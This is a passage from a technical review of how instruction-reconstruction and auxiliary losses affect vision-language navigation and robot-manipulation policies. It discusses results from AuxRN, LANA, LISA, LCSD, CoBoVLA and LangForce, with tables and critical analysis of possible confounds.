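$\mathrm{Attn}$ takes a weighted average of the items in a list, with weights set by the quantity after the semicolon. The LSTM is a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next. At each step, the navigator averages 36 views of its surroundings into $v_t$ and updates its visual memory $h_t$. It then uses $h_t$ to pick out the relevant words, $c_t$, and chooses its action from them.

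The retelling decoder reads $h_0,\dots,h_T$, and not the word averages $c_t$. So the states it reads have been influenced by the instruction, but only through $c_{t-1}$, which determines how much each view counts. (The text of the paper identifies this term as the previous step's mixture of words and vision, though the symbol in the printed formula is ambiguous. If it were the visual memory instead, the instruction wouldn't affect these states at all on a demonstrated route.)

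This leaves a limited way to copy the instruction. The navigator could look at the ceiling when the instruction mentions a bedroom and at the floor when it mentions a kitchen, and the decoder could learn that code. But it would be hard to pass a whole sentence this way in a few steps. A more useful way to lower the loss is to look at the stairs when the instruction mentions stairs, because the word is easier to predict from a memory that contains them. The gain probably came at least partly from this better visual attention.

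However, the loss can't directly reward the navigator for walking a better route. Zhu and colleagues applied it only while the navigator followed demonstrations, and left it out of reinforcement learning because the navigator's own routes could stray too far from the instruction. The decoder therefore learned to describe the demonstrator's route, which was correct whether or not the navigator would have chosen it. The loss's gradient reached the navigator's memory and language encoder, but not the final layer that compares possible moves.

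### Recovering more words without navigating better

Zhu and colleagues compared retelling with their own version of the critic reward and with two other ways of building the decoder.

| Training | Word accuracy, new buildings | SPL, new buildings | SPL, training buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retelling | – | 42.89 | 55.87 |
| Critic reward | 18.88% | 43.44 | 52.77 |
| Retelling without the correct earlier words | 25.04% | 43.78 | 54.95 |
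| Retelling with the navigator's language encoder | 38.49% | 44.47 | 57.23 |
| Standard retelling | 25.95% | 45.24 | 56.99 |

The critic reward raised the score by only 0.55 points in new buildings and lowered it by 3.1 in the training buildings. The experiment used a different navigator from RCM, and its reward was the negative of the speaker's loss rather than a normalised probability, so it isn't an exact replication. Still, the result makes the original 1.9-point gain in success look less dependable.

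The decoder that shared the navigator's language encoder predicted 38.49% of words correctly in new buildings, compared with 25.95% for the standard decoder, but its navigator had a slightly lower SPL. Zhu and colleagues infer that the shared version overfitted to retelling. However, ordinary overfitting would make the decoder more accurate in familiar buildings than in new ones, and its accuracy in familiar buildings was lower, at 34.85%.

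A leak seems more likely. The standard decoder has its own network for reading the words, and uses each result to decide which route states to attend to. The navigator's encoder reads the sentence in both directions, so its representation of each position reflects the word at that position and the words after it. If the shared decoder used those representations, it already had information about the word it was supposed to predict. It couldn't pass the word straight to the output, which is computed from an average of route states, but it could learn to attend to different states for different words. (The formula for the standard decoder doesn't show the usual one-word offset either, so its accuracy could be inflated too.)

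The difference in navigation is too small to show that sharing did harm. The shared version scored 0.77 SPL points lower in new buildings but slightly higher in the training buildings. Zhu and colleagues also report two SPL scores for standard retelling in the training buildings, 56.99 in this comparison and 57.71 in another, which differ by about as much. It is safer to conclude that recovering 12.5 points more of the words did not detectably improve navigation. Hejna and colleagues found a similar mismatch in BabyAI.

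### Training the speaker and the follower together

Speaker and follower can also train each other while remaining separate networks. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Cycle-Consistent Learning for Instruction Following and Generation in Vision-Language Navigation*, connected them with two losses. In one, the speaker describes a recorded route and the follower has to reproduce the route from the description. In the other, the follower walks a route for an instruction and the speaker has to recover the instruction from that route. The exact form of this second loss is hard to optimise, so they used an upper bound:

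$$\bar\Delta = -\sum_r P_F(r\mid d)\,\log P_S(d\mid r)$$

This is an instruction-prediction loss on the follower's own routes. The follower's gradient is almost the same as RCM's, with $\log P_S(d\mid r)$ as the reward and its recent average subtracted to reduce noise. But here the speaker isn't frozen and also learns from the routes the follower walks.

Wang and colleagues tested the losses on the follower from the Speaker-Follower system, in new buildings:

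| Joint training | Success | SPL | Speaker's SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 21.0 | 18.8 |
| Instruction → route → instruction | 28.6% | 20.5 | 19.5 |
| Route → instruction → route | 33.2% | 23.7 | 19.2 |
| Both | 35.1% | 25.4 | 19.6 |
| Both, plus routes without human instructions | 37.7% | 26.7 | 19.8 |
| Altered buildings only | 41.7% | 35.6 | 20.0 |
| Everything | 43.5% | 38.1 | 20.7 |

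A loss requiring the instruction to be recoverable from the follower's route lowered success by 1.3 points when added alone and raised it by 1.9 points when added alongside the other loss. Neither change is much larger than sampling error. This loss improved the speaker, so the follower's lack of progress wasn't due to a failure to learn the task.

One possible reason is that the speaker learned to produce the original instruction even when the follower took the wrong route. If the follower enters the kitchen when told to enter the bedroom, this loss trains the speaker to produce "bedroom" for a route into the kitchen, which weakens the penalty for going there again. Training on human instructions counteracts this, and the speaker's higher SPICE score suggests that its language didn't become a private code. A critic that stays frozen while the follower trains, like RCM's, avoids the problem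 because it can't adapt to the follower's mistakes.

The opposite loss worked better, giving the follower new descriptions of correct routes much as back-translation does, except that the speaker keeps learning. The largest gain came from a third network that replaced some of a building's visual features with those of another building and was meant to preserve the features relevant to the instruction. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that a lack of variety in the training buildings limits these navigators.

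### Choosing the action that best explains the instruction

Kurita and Cho (2020), in *Generative Language-Grounded Policy in Vision-and-Language Navigation with Bayes' Rule*, made instruction prediction the policy itself. At each step, a language model calculates how probable the instruction would be after each possible action, and the navigator takes the action that makes it most probable. If $h$ is everything the navigator has seen and done so far, and all actions are equally likely before it reads the instruction, Bayes' rule gives

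$$P(a\mid d,h)=\frac{P(d\mid a,h)}{\sum_{a'}P(d\mid a',h)}$$

Unlike the speaker that ranks finished routes, this model requires no search and can choose an action without using information about where it leads.

Kurita and Cho point out that training the language model only to predict the instruction after the correct action might not be enough, because the model could learn to describe the scene and give the instruction the same probability after every action. Their loss therefore also lowers the instruction's probability after the other actions. This makes the loss the ordinary log-probability of the correct action, calculated from the instruction's probability after each action.

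This design makes it harder for the navigator to ignore the instruction, but not impossible. If the language model's predictions didn't depend on the action, every action would tie and the navigator would choose at random. But the navigator could still always enter the nearest bedroom, whatever the instruction, if the model gave every sensible instruction a low probability after any other action and assigned the remaining probability to sentences that nobody would write.

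In new buildings, Kurita and Cho's instruction-predicting policy succeeded 43.4% of the time, compared with 38.0% for an ordinary policy that predicts actions. With Fried and colleagues' synthetic instructions as extra training data, the rates were 47.6% and 43.1%. In the training buildings, the instruction-predicting policy did worse than the ordinary one without the extra data (48.1% compared with 51.9%) but better with it. Kurita and Cho expected an advantage because predicting a whole instruction provides a richer training signal than predicting one action. Their policy also started from a language model that had already learned to describe complete routes, which may explain some of its advantage in new buildings.

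### One network that follows and describes

*LANA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains one network to follow instructions and describe routes. A route encoder and a text encoder both feed two decoders, one that chooses actions and one that writes descriptions. When the network describes a route, the text encoder receives only the words written so far and the route encoder receives no text, so the network can't copy the rest of the instruction and must work out each new word from the route and the earlier words.

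The description loss trains both encoders but not the decoder that chooses actions. It can therefore teach the network to represent a doorway in a way that fits the word "doorway", but only the action loss teaches it what to do when the instruction mentions one. Wang and colleagues separated the effects of the two tasks in pretraining, which used about 6.5 million mostly synthetic instructions, and in fine-tuning on R2R:

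| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Success, new buildings | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Following | 52.1% | 48.3 |
| None | Following and describing | 53.1% | 48.9 |
| Following | Following | 61.3% | 55.4 |
| Following and describing | Following | 65.7% | 59.9 |
| Following and describing | Following and describing | 67.9% | 61.6 |

Describing routes helped most in pretraining, where it added 4.4 points. Pretraining also included a third task, judging whether an instruction matched a route, which may account for some of that gain if the following-only version lacked it. In fine-tuning, describing routes added 2.2 points after joint pretraining and 1.0 without any pretraining. The 2.2-point gain shrank to 1 point on the R2R test set and 0.2 on R4R's longer routes. These results suggest that describing routes mainly helps the agent learn general features from a large dataset.

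The navigator's descriptions don't necessarily explain its behaviour. In one example, it walked into a storeroom and generated a description of entering a bedroom. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that it went in because it mistook the storeroom for a bedroom. This could be right, since both decoders use the same route encoder. But the describing decoder processes the route after the fact, without access to the computation that chose the action, so it could have produced the same description if the navigator had gone in for some other reason.

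### Navigators built on large models

*Aux-Think* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent test of retelling. It trained an eight-billion-parameter vision-language model on R2R-CE with three kinds of prompt. With the first, the model chooses actions. With the second, it receives only the images from a demonstrated route and writes the instruction. With the third, it writes the reasoning for a single step, using text that a larger model generated.

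| Training | Success, new buildings | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 35.1% | 30.2 |
| With reasoning | 41.3% | 35.8 |
| With reasoning and instructions | 44.2% | 38.9 |
| With both, predicting several actions at once | 46.0% | 40.5 |

Learning to recover the instruction raised the success rate by 2.9 points when added to reasoning. Wang and colleagues didn't test it without reasoning, so its effect alone is unknown. The instruction isn't part of the input for the recovery task, so the model can't copy it. As in AuxRN, though, the route is the demonstrator's, and the loss doesn't depend on where the model would have gone.

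The method works better as training than as something the model does while navigating. When the model had to write its reasoning before each action, success fell to 11.4%, and each step took about 31 seconds instead of 1.25. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the model had learned to reason only about correct routes, so once it went off course its reasoning became unreliable and led to further mistakes.

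Other recent systems have mostly tried different additions. *SimpleVLN* lists memory for long image streams, encoders for three-dimensional geometry, separate planning and control systems, and explicit reasoning. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *StageVLN*, discuss AuxRN's retelling loss but chose three other training targets for their four-billion-parameter navigator:

- **Geometry.** The navigator's image features have to match those of a frozen model that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes.
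- **Heading.** The navigator has to predict how far it has turned since each of several earlier images.
- **Progress.** The navigator has to predict what fraction of the demonstrated route's forward movements it has completed. It makes this prediction from a state computed before it receives the correct action, so it can't use that action as a clue.

They removed all the extra components after training. On R2R-CE, the results in new buildings were:

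| Extra losses | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 42.3 |
| Geometry | 52.3% | 46.7 |
| Geometry and heading | 50.0% | 43.8 |
| Geometry and progress | 53.2% | 48.7 |
| Heading and progress | 54.4% | 48.6 |
| All three | 55.4% | 48.4 |

Heading and progress together raised success by 7.9 points, and both labels come from the recorded actions, so nobody had to write more text. Heading's effect depended on whether progress was also included. It lowered success by 2.3 points when added to geometry alone, but raised it by 2.2 points when added to geometry and progress. With a better geometry model, the complete system reached 56.3% success. Dao and colleagues didn't test retelling, so these results don't show that it would have helped less.

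The progress loss may also train the navigator to rely on its instruction more than retelling does. Images taken halfway down a hall show how far the robot has come but not how far it has left to go, because that depends on the destination. The navigator can only guess the destination from the building or get it from the instruction. A retelling decoder reads the completed route, so it can describe the destination even if the navigator never identified it.

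## Can a skill code that must reconstruct the instruction serve as the goal?

Any goal in a policy's hidden states may be hard to find. Skill codes give the goal a fixed place, because the policy receives a code instead of the instruction. An experimenter can set the code by hand and watch what the robot does. In the clearest experiment of this kind, one code made a robot arm close a drawer. There is much less evidence that codes work better as goals when a decoder has to reconstruct the instruction from them.

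### Choosing from a codebook

Vector quantisation replaces a vector with the nearest entry in a learned table, called a codebook. An encoder computes a vector $\tilde z$, and the system passes on the closest of the $K$ entries $e_1,\dots,e_K$:

$$z = e_{k^*}, \qquad k^* = \arg\min_k \lVert \tilde z - e_k \rVert^2$$

Suppose the codebook has two entries, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the encoder outputs $(0.8, 0.3)$. The first entry is closer, so the policy receives $(1,0)$, as it would if the encoder had output $(0.9, 0.1)$. With 20 entries, each choice carries at most $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3, bits.

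Training moves each entry towards the average of the encoder outputs assigned to it, much like k-means clustering. The encoder is harder to train. A small change in $\tilde z$ usually doesn't change which entry is nearest, so the gradient is zero. The usual solution, a straight-through estimator, copies the gradient from $z$ back to $\tilde z$ as if the replacement had not happened. A "commitment" loss also pulls $\tilde z$ towards the entry that replaces it.

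In LISA, the encoder reads the instruction and the observations so far, and chooses a new code every ten steps. The policy receives the code and recent observations. The whole system trains on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LISA}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + 0.25\,\lVert \mathrm{sg}[z] - \tilde z \rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ means that the gradient treats $z$ as a constant.

*LISA* argues that a decoder is unnecessary because the mutual information between code and instruction is $I(z;\ell) = H(z) - H(z\mid \ell)$. The commitment loss is supposed to lower $H(z\mid \ell)$, while the need to predict varied actions is supposed to keep $H(z)$ high. But no term in the loss directly maintains $H(z)$. If the encoder always chose the same code, both entropies would be zero, and the code would carry no information about the instruction.

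The paper's estimate of mutual information rises during training, but this doesn't show that the codes depend on the words of the instruction. The estimate uses embeddings that combine the instruction with the observations, so an encoder that chose its codes from the scene alone could also get a high value.

### One code that closes the drawer

The main tests used LOReL, a simulated table with a drawer, a faucet and two mugs. Its 50,000 recordings show a robot acting largely at random, and people described afterwards what it did. LISA succeeded on 66.7% of trials when it received the exact state of the scene, compared with 33.3% for a similar policy that received the instruction directly. With camera images, the rates were 40% and 15%. On BabyAI's BossLevel, LISA was ahead by about five points with 1,000 demonstrations but slightly behind with 10,000 and 100,000.

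Success rates can't show what an individual code does, so the researchers switched off the encoder and gave the policy the same code for an entire episode. Given code 14, the arm closed the drawer with several starting positions and random seeds. The words most associated with that code were also about closing the drawer.

A separate experiment tested whether the instruction determined when the encoder chose code 14. Every episode started with the drawer wide open, so the robot could always close it. The encoder chose code 14 in all 20 runs for each of "close drawer", "close container" and "push drawer", though LISA failed on "push container". It never chose code 14 for twelve other commands, including "open drawer", "rotate drawer" and "push mug".

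These two experiments are strong evidence that the instruction affects the code and the code affects what the arm does. Changing the words changed the code while the scene stayed the same, and the code was enough to make the arm close the drawer without any words. A probe could have shown only that the code was related to the instruction. Code 14 therefore comes close to being a goal variable for this task, although it is uncertain how reliable it is under new wordings.

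There is much less evidence for the other 19 codes. *LISA* shows one episode with code 4 turning the faucet left and one with code 15 moving the white mug right. It describes code 14 as having "a high degree of success" but gives no success rate for any fixed code. Closing the drawer was also unusually easy for LISA. When the image-based model chose its own codes, it closed the drawer in 100% of trials but never turned the faucet left. The policy conditioned directly on the instruction closed the drawer in only 10% of trials, which makes it less likely that the arm tends to push the drawer shut whatever the code. A better test would start with the drawer open, hold each of the 20 codes fixed in turn, and count every outcome.

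The researchers also tried planning by hand. To close the drawer and then turn the faucet right, they ran code 14 for 20 steps and code 2 for the next 20. This worked in one episode they show. In another, the arm closed the drawer but pulled it open again while reaching for the faucet. They say manual planning worked less well than the trained encoder because a code's effect also depends on what has happened so far, which people can't tell from the words associated with the code.

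Even a reliable code would be a goal for only part of a longer task. The encoder rereads the instruction every ten steps and selects the next code. If the instruction is to close the drawer and then turn the faucet, code 14 doesn't record that the faucet still has to be turned, so that information has to come from the encoder.

### What the reconstruction loss adds

Ju and colleagues argue that LISA's single encoder doesn't connect codes to language reliably enough. Their method, Language Conditioned Skill Discovery (LCSD), chooses a code at every step and adds a decoder that reads the codes from the whole demonstration. Its objective is the sum of two kinds of mutual information. Writing $\mathbf z$ for the sequence of codes and $z$ for one code,

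$$\mathcal{F} = I(\mathbf z;\ell) + I(\ell;z\mid s)$$

The first term asks whether the sequence identifies the instruction. The second asks whether a single code tells us more about the instruction than the current state $s$ does. Expanding both gives

$$\mathcal{F} = \underbrace{H(\ell) - H(\ell\mid\mathbf z)}_{I(\mathbf z;\ell)} + \underbrace{H(z\mid s) - H(z\mid \ell,s)}_{I(\ell;z\mid s)}$$

The dataset fixes $H(\ell)$, which leaves three terms for training to change:

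| Term | What a high value of $\mathcal F$ requires | How LCSD handles it |
|---|---|---|
| $H(\ell\mid\mathbf z)$ | Codes that identify the instruction | Trains a decoder, using the variational bound |
| $H(z\mid \ell,s)$ | A predictable code for each instruction and state | Trains the encoder with the commitment loss |
| $H(z\mid s)$ | Varied codes within the same state | Replaces it with $H(z)$ and resets little-used codes |

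The decoder's target is the instruction's embedding from CLIP, whose text encoder stays frozen. The training loss for the codes is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{skill}} = \lVert q_\phi(U(\mathbf z)) - E(\ell)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert \tilde z - \mathrm{sg}[z]\rVert^2$$

Here $U$ keeps one code from each run of identical codes, $q_\phi$ is the decoder and $E$ is CLIP. Squared error corresponds to a log-probability if we assume the decoder's errors are normally distributed with fixed variance. The decoder's gradient reaches the encoder through the straight-through estimator, but it doesn't train the layers that turn a code into movement.

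The third row of the table is the weak point. Ju and colleagues justify replacing $H(z\mid s)$ with $H(z)$ by assuming that codes are mostly independent of the state, but a visual shortcut violates that assumption. Suppose two scenes are equally common, and the instruction is always "open the drawer" in the first and "turn the faucet" in the second. The encoder could use code 1 for the first scene and code 2 for the second. The decoder would recover every instruction, and the commitment loss could be zero. $H(z)$ would be 1 bit because the two codes are equally common, but $H(z\mid s)$ and $I(\ell;z\mid s)$ would both be zero.

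The assumption is more reasonable on LOReL, where several tasks are possible on the same table, so the decoder can't reach a low loss unless the codes carry information from the instruction. But as with any internal state that a decoder reads, the policy could still ignore the difference between two codes, and only the action loss penalises this.

### Better results or fewer unused codes?

LCSD's policy is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action in steps. To test the codes, Ju and colleagues gave the same kind of policy the instruction's CLIP embedding instead of the codes. The table shows success rates and the reported variation between runs.

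| Test | Diffusion policy given the instruction | LCSD |
|---|---|---|
| LOReL, exact state | 43.0% ± 1.5 | 60.2% ± 5.7 |
| LOReL, images | 36.6% ± 3.8 | 45.5% ± 5.1 |
| CALVIN | 37.5% ± 2.6 | 35.6% ± 1.8 |
| BabyAI GoToSeq | 65.2% ± 8.6 | 67.8% ± 8.2 |
| BabyAI SynthSeq | 55.1% ± 2.5 | 57.6% ± 2.2 |
| BabyAI BossLevel | 55.0% ± 3.4 | 60.5% ± 7.4 |

Only the LOReL results show a clear advantage for the codes. The BabyAI differences are about as large as the variation between runs, or smaller. On CALVIN, the codes did slightly worse than the instruction. That test used only 1,216 demonstrations of single tasks, so there was little to gain from dividing an instruction into parts. The codes raised success at moving a slider right from 50% to 100% but lowered it at turning on a light bulb from 63% to 13%. The success rates for individual tasks are all close to multiples of one eighth, which suggests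 eight trials per task, so these differences could easily be noise.

Another possible explanation for the gain on LOReL is that LCSD used more of its codebook. In codebook collapse, the encoder selects only a few entries. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) explains that the nearest-entry rule doesn't guarantee that every code receives an input. An unused code gets no updates to bring it closer to the encoder's outputs, so it can remain unused. A good starting codebook may not prevent this. In an experiment in *NSVQ* (2026), the codebook started from clusters of a trained encoder's outputs, but the number of codes in use still fell as the encoder kept changing.

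When Ju and colleagues ran LISA's official implementation on LOReL, it used only two skill codes and succeeded on 6.7% of trials, compared with 66.7% in the original paper. A single choice between two codes carries at most one bit, which is too little to distinguish the six tasks tested. The gap in success rates means that LISA's original result may depend on details that are hard to reproduce.

LCSD counts how often the encoder selects each code and, only early in training, periodically replaces little-used codes with recent encoder outputs. The encoder is likely to select the replacements because they are close to vectors it produces. Resetting codes can also help without a language loss. In *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026), resetting them improved input reconstruction in both architectures tested.

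To measure what the decoder adds, one has to compare two systems that both reset their codes. Ju and colleagues did this with LISA's transformer policy but not with the diffusion policy. These are the success rates on LOReL for instructions from the training data:

| Policy | Code resets | Instruction decoder | Exact state | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | No | No | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| Transformer | Yes | No | 43.4% | 23.5% |
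| Transformer | Yes | Yes | 43.3% | 30.3% |
| Diffusion | No | No | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| Diffusion | Yes | Yes | 60.2% | 50.8% |

With exact state, the resets added 37.4 points to the transformer policy, and the decoder then added nothing. With images, the decoder added 6.8 points. When reworded instructions are included, the decoder lowered the transformer's average from 30.1% to 27.8% with exact state and raised it from 22.0% to 30.2% with images. The decoder may therefore help when the encoder has to work from images, but the evidence is mixed.

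The diffusion policy gained 30.2 points with exact state when it received both changes together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. The decoder may also help by reducing collapse, since adding it on BossLevel increased the variety of codes in use even without resets. But training the codes to stay varied might reduce collapse just as well, without reconstructing the instruction.

### When two tasks share a code

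After training LCSD, Ju and colleagues associated its code 0 with both turning the faucet handle right and opening the drawer. They consider this reasonable because the faucet stands in front of the drawer, so moving the handle aside helps the arm reach the drawer.

If code 0 serves both tasks, it doesn't specify which one the robot should carry out. An observer who knows only that the code is 0 and considers both tasks equally likely still has one bit of uncertainty about the instruction. The policy would have to choose a task based on the scene, do both, or wait for a different code at a later step. If it waits, the sequence of codes could identify the task even though code 0 alone doesn't. But holding code 0 fixed would then remove the information the policy needs.

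The overlap may also come from how the researchers associated words with codes. They followed *LISA*, which counts every word of an instruction towards every code used in that episode. If the instruction is "open drawer and turn faucet right", a code that only opens the drawer also counts as a faucet code. Holding code 0 fixed with the faucet already out of the way would help separate these explanations.

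### Learning codes from movements

*Discrete Latent Plans via Semantic Skill Abstractions* (Jiang, Wang and Lu, 2025) attributes collapse to training the codebook and the instruction-reading module together. Its method, LADS, trains a separate encoder to turn each segment of a demonstrated movement into a code. The low-level policy has to reproduce the movement from that code, and a further loss requires the sequence of codes to predict the instruction. Another module learns to predict the next code from the instruction and past observations.

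Because the movement encoder doesn't receive the instruction, it can't copy the words to the decoder through otherwise irrelevant differences between codes, which LCSD allows. It has to find information about the instruction in the recording. But if the scene nearly always predicts the next code, the module that chooses codes when the robot acts can still use the visual shortcut. Jiang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on LOReL and in a simulated kitchen, but higher success alone wouldn't rule out this shortcut.

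*Lost in Reconstruction* (Li, Jangir and colleagues, 2026) introduces SALT, a method that uses instruction recovery to improve the codes in which a VLA outputs its actions. SALT represents each eight-step movement with seven codes. During training, a frozen language model has to generate the instruction from all the codes in a demonstration. The codebook is then fixed, and an ordinary VLA learns to output the codes from images and words.

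In SimplerEnv, the VLA with SALT succeeded on 71.9% of 96 trials, compared with 42.7% when the codes had been trained only to reconstruct movements. Both used the same architecture, data and VLA training, so this is much cleaner evidence for an instruction-recovery loss than the LCSD comparison. The gain was largest for putting an eggplant in a basket, where success rose from 33.3% to 79.2%.

SALT's codes distinguish some kinds of movement more clearly. For one code, 98% of the movements came from demonstrations labelled "flip". But a classifier predicting the verb from the codes improved only from 54.5% to 58.7% accuracy, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established why better-organised codes improve control. The codes also come after the VLA has processed its instruction. They represent movements, so a policy could use them to carry out the wrong task very well. The four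 test tasks involve different objects, which makes it hard to tell whether the policy follows instructions better or just moves better.

### What happens when the code is for the wrong task

*CoBoVLA* (Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal, 2026) provides a much larger test of whether codes control the task. It trains a codebook on paraphrases of instructions. Each instruction becomes six codes, from which a decoder has to generate a different paraphrase. The codes of the two paraphrases also have to be predictable from each other. A smaller text encoder then learns to produce these codes. A planner uses them and the camera images to produce a sequence of movement codes, and an actor carries out the movements. The planner and the actor never receive the words of the instruction.

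Unlike the encoders in LISA and LCSD, CoBoVLA's text encoder doesn't receive images of the scene, so it can't choose codes by inferring the task from them. The planner could still do that, but the tests used LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share a scene, so the scene alone doesn't identify the task. CoBoVLA succeeded on 91.4% of trials with the standard instructions and 81.1% with 4,092 new paraphrases.

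In 181 of the paraphrase trials, the text encoder produced the exact codes of another task. None of these trials succeeded at the requested task, and in 175 of them the planner followed the plan for the other task. For example, when "sideboard" replaced "cabinet" in "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", the encoder usually produced the codes for putting the bowl on the plate, and the robot put it there.

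Nobody assigned these wrong codes at random, but the words could affect the robot only through the codes, so the errors work much like an intervention. They also cover far more trials than LISA's pictured episodes. The figure of 175 comes from comparing the planned movement codes with demonstrations, so it doesn't mean that the robot completed the other task 175 times. This method identified the right task in 93.7% of successful standard trials.

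The individual codes have less clear meanings. Arora and colleagues describe one of the six positions as the object and the other five as the goal. The object code for the bowl is 27, but 27 also appears in the codes for turning on the stove and opening the middle drawer. The goal code 13 covers both putting the bowl on the plate and putting the wine bottle on the rack. Only the combination of codes identifies the task. If the encoder built codes for "put the bowl on the rack" from these parts, it would produce the same six codes as for "put the bowl on the plate".

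For these ten tasks, a plain task number might work as well. Arora and colleagues mention a tiny policy that receives one of 40 task numbers instead of an instruction and succeeds on 95.8% of LIBERO trials. They acknowledge that they didn't test the simpler approach of matching each paraphrase to the closest standard instruction and giving that to an existing policy. They also didn't train the codebook without its decoder, so we again don't know how much instruction recovery contributes.

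The robot often failed in unfamiliar scenes even when the codes were correct. The group gave CoBoVLA instructions with two steps, though each of its demonstrations had only one. The text encoder produced the right codes in the right order in 138 of 160 trials, but the robot completed both steps in only 74 of those. When it had to open a drawer and then move a bowl or a bottle, it opened the drawer in all 20 trials, then knocked it shut in 18 of them while reaching for the object.

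## Do mutual-information objectives make vision-language-action models follow instructions?

A skill code is a very narrow channel between the instruction and the robot's movements. Lian and colleagues' LangForce uses a wider channel of 64 vectors and adds a loss intended to increase the conditional mutual information between instruction and action. Robots trained this way succeed more often than the baseline in simulation and on a physical arm. But the loss never involves an action chosen under the instruction, so it can't measure that information. The improvement probably has other causes.

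### One model, two orders of input

LangForce starts from Bayes' rule. With $s$ for the scene, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a$ for the action,

$$\pi(a\mid s,\ell)=\frac{p(\ell\mid a,s)\,p(a\mid s)}{p(\ell\mid s)}$$

Here $p(a\mid s)$ is an image-only policy, which covers whatever the robot might do in this scene. Dividing by it and taking logarithms gives the pointwise mutual information:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s,\ell)}{p(a\mid s)}=\log p(\ell\mid a,s)-\log p(\ell\mid s)$$

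If a table holds a mug and a bowl, and the instructions to take each are equally common, the mutual information between instruction and action is 1 bit for a policy that follows instructions and zero for one that always takes the mug.

To estimate these quantities, Lian and colleagues use the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL. It reads its input in order, and each token can draw only on the tokens before it. They add 64 learnable "query" tokens and pass only the hidden states of those tokens to the action head, the network that produces the movement. During training, the model processes every example twice, with the queries in a different place each time:

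| | Image-only branch | Full branch |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the input | Image, queries, instruction | Image, instruction, queries |
| What the queries can draw on | Image | Image and instruction |
| What the instruction's words can draw on | Image and queries | Image |
| Runs when the robot acts | No | Yes |

Call the queries' hidden states $H_{\text{image}}$ in the first branch and $H_{\text{full}}$ in the second. The total loss is

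$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}(H_{\text{full}})+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}(H_{\text{image}})-\beta R$$

$$R=\log q(\ell\mid s,H_{\text{image}})-\mathrm{sg}\big[\log q(\ell\mid s)\big]$$

with $\lambda=0.3$ and $\beta=0.1$. The model's own next-word probabilities supply $q$, and $\mathrm{sg}$ again marks a quantity that the gradient treats as a constant. This stops training from raising $R$ directly by making the model worse at predicting the instruction from the image. A second stop-gradient lets the image-only action loss train the action head but not the vision-language model, so that this loss doesn't teach the larger model a visual shortcut.

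### Where the eleven points come from

The main test is SimplerEnv, with four tasks and 480 trials per task. The baseline, QwenGR00T, uses the same vision-language model and the same kind of action head, but without the queries or the extra losses.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| QwenGR00T | 55.2% |
| QwenGR00T, also predicting the instruction from the image | 56.9% |
| Queries only | 57.5% |
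| Queries and both action losses, no log-ratio term | 61.3% |
| Queries and log-ratio term, no image-only action loss | 63.3% |
| Complete LangForce | 66.5% |

The queries add 2.3 points to the baseline. Adding the image-only action loss next gains 3.8 points, and then adding the log-ratio term gains 5.2. In the opposite order, the log-ratio term adds 5.8 points and the action loss adds 3.2. So roughly half of the gain comes from the term meant to maximise information, and the rest comes from changes that don't involve predicting the instruction.

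Sampling error on the LangForce versions is only about one point, though the paper reports no repeated training runs. Lian and colleagues took the baseline figure from earlier published results. Its four task scores (87.5%, 50.0%, 29.2% and 54.2%) are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests only 24 trials per task. If so, the baseline's sampling error is about five points, and the true gain could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 points. More than half of the measured gain comes from one task, putting an eggplant in a basket, where success rose from 54.2% to 79.2%.

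The average depends a good deal on the weight $\beta$. It was 65.5% at 0.2 but fell to 61.6% at 0.3, about the same as without the log-ratio term. The published setting is the best of those tried on the same four tasks, so 66.5% is probably a slight overestimate. One passage in the paper lists 63.5% for the complete model, perhaps a figure left over from an earlier version. If that figure is correct, the log-ratio term adds only 2.2 points.

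None of this shows directly that the robot follows instructions better. Each of the four SimplerEnv tasks has its own scene, and *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that policies can often complete such tasks without relying on the instruction. A model would therefore also score higher if it only became more reliable at grasping eggplants.

RoboCasa allows a better check, because Lian and colleagues also have scores there for the model trained with its instructions masked. LangForce raised the average over 24 tasks from 47.8% to 52.6%. Grouping the tasks shows where the gain occurred:

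| Tasks | Masked model | QwenGR00T | LangForce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object away and close the door or drawer (6) | 54.0% | 50.3% | 55.7% |
| Move an object from a cutting board (5) | 45.2% | 52.8% | 53.2% |
| Move an object from a placemat (4) | 32.5% | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| Move an object from a tray (5) | 44.8% | 39.2% | 47.2% |
| Move an object from a plate (4) | 42.0% | 58.5% | 58.5% |

Most of LangForce's gain on RoboCasa doesn't seem to require better use of language. If LangForce worked by making the policy use its instructions, the gain should be largest on the plate tasks, where instructions help most and the ordinary model beat the masked one by 16.5 points. LangForce added nothing there. Nearly two thirds of the total gain came from the first and fourth groups, where the masked model had already beaten the ordinary one, and LangForce beat the masked model by only about two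 points in those groups. The placemat tasks do fit the intended explanation, and with 200 to 300 trials per group the individual differences are noisy.

On LIBERO Goal, where ten tasks share a scene, LangForce scored 99.4% and the baseline 97.4%. Lian and colleagues say this confirms that their method overcomes the shortcut. But the baseline had little room to improve, and LangForce gained more on the Long suite (from 92.0% to 95.2%), where the masked model reaches 86%.

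The results on a physical arm are harder to explain away:

| Test | QwenGR00T | $\pi_{0.5}$ | LangForce |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block, familiar colour | 21/30 | 25/30 | 25/30 |
| Two blocks, familiar colours | 14/30 | 19/30 | 18/30 |
| Three blocks, familiar colours | 9/30 | 13/30 | 14/30 |
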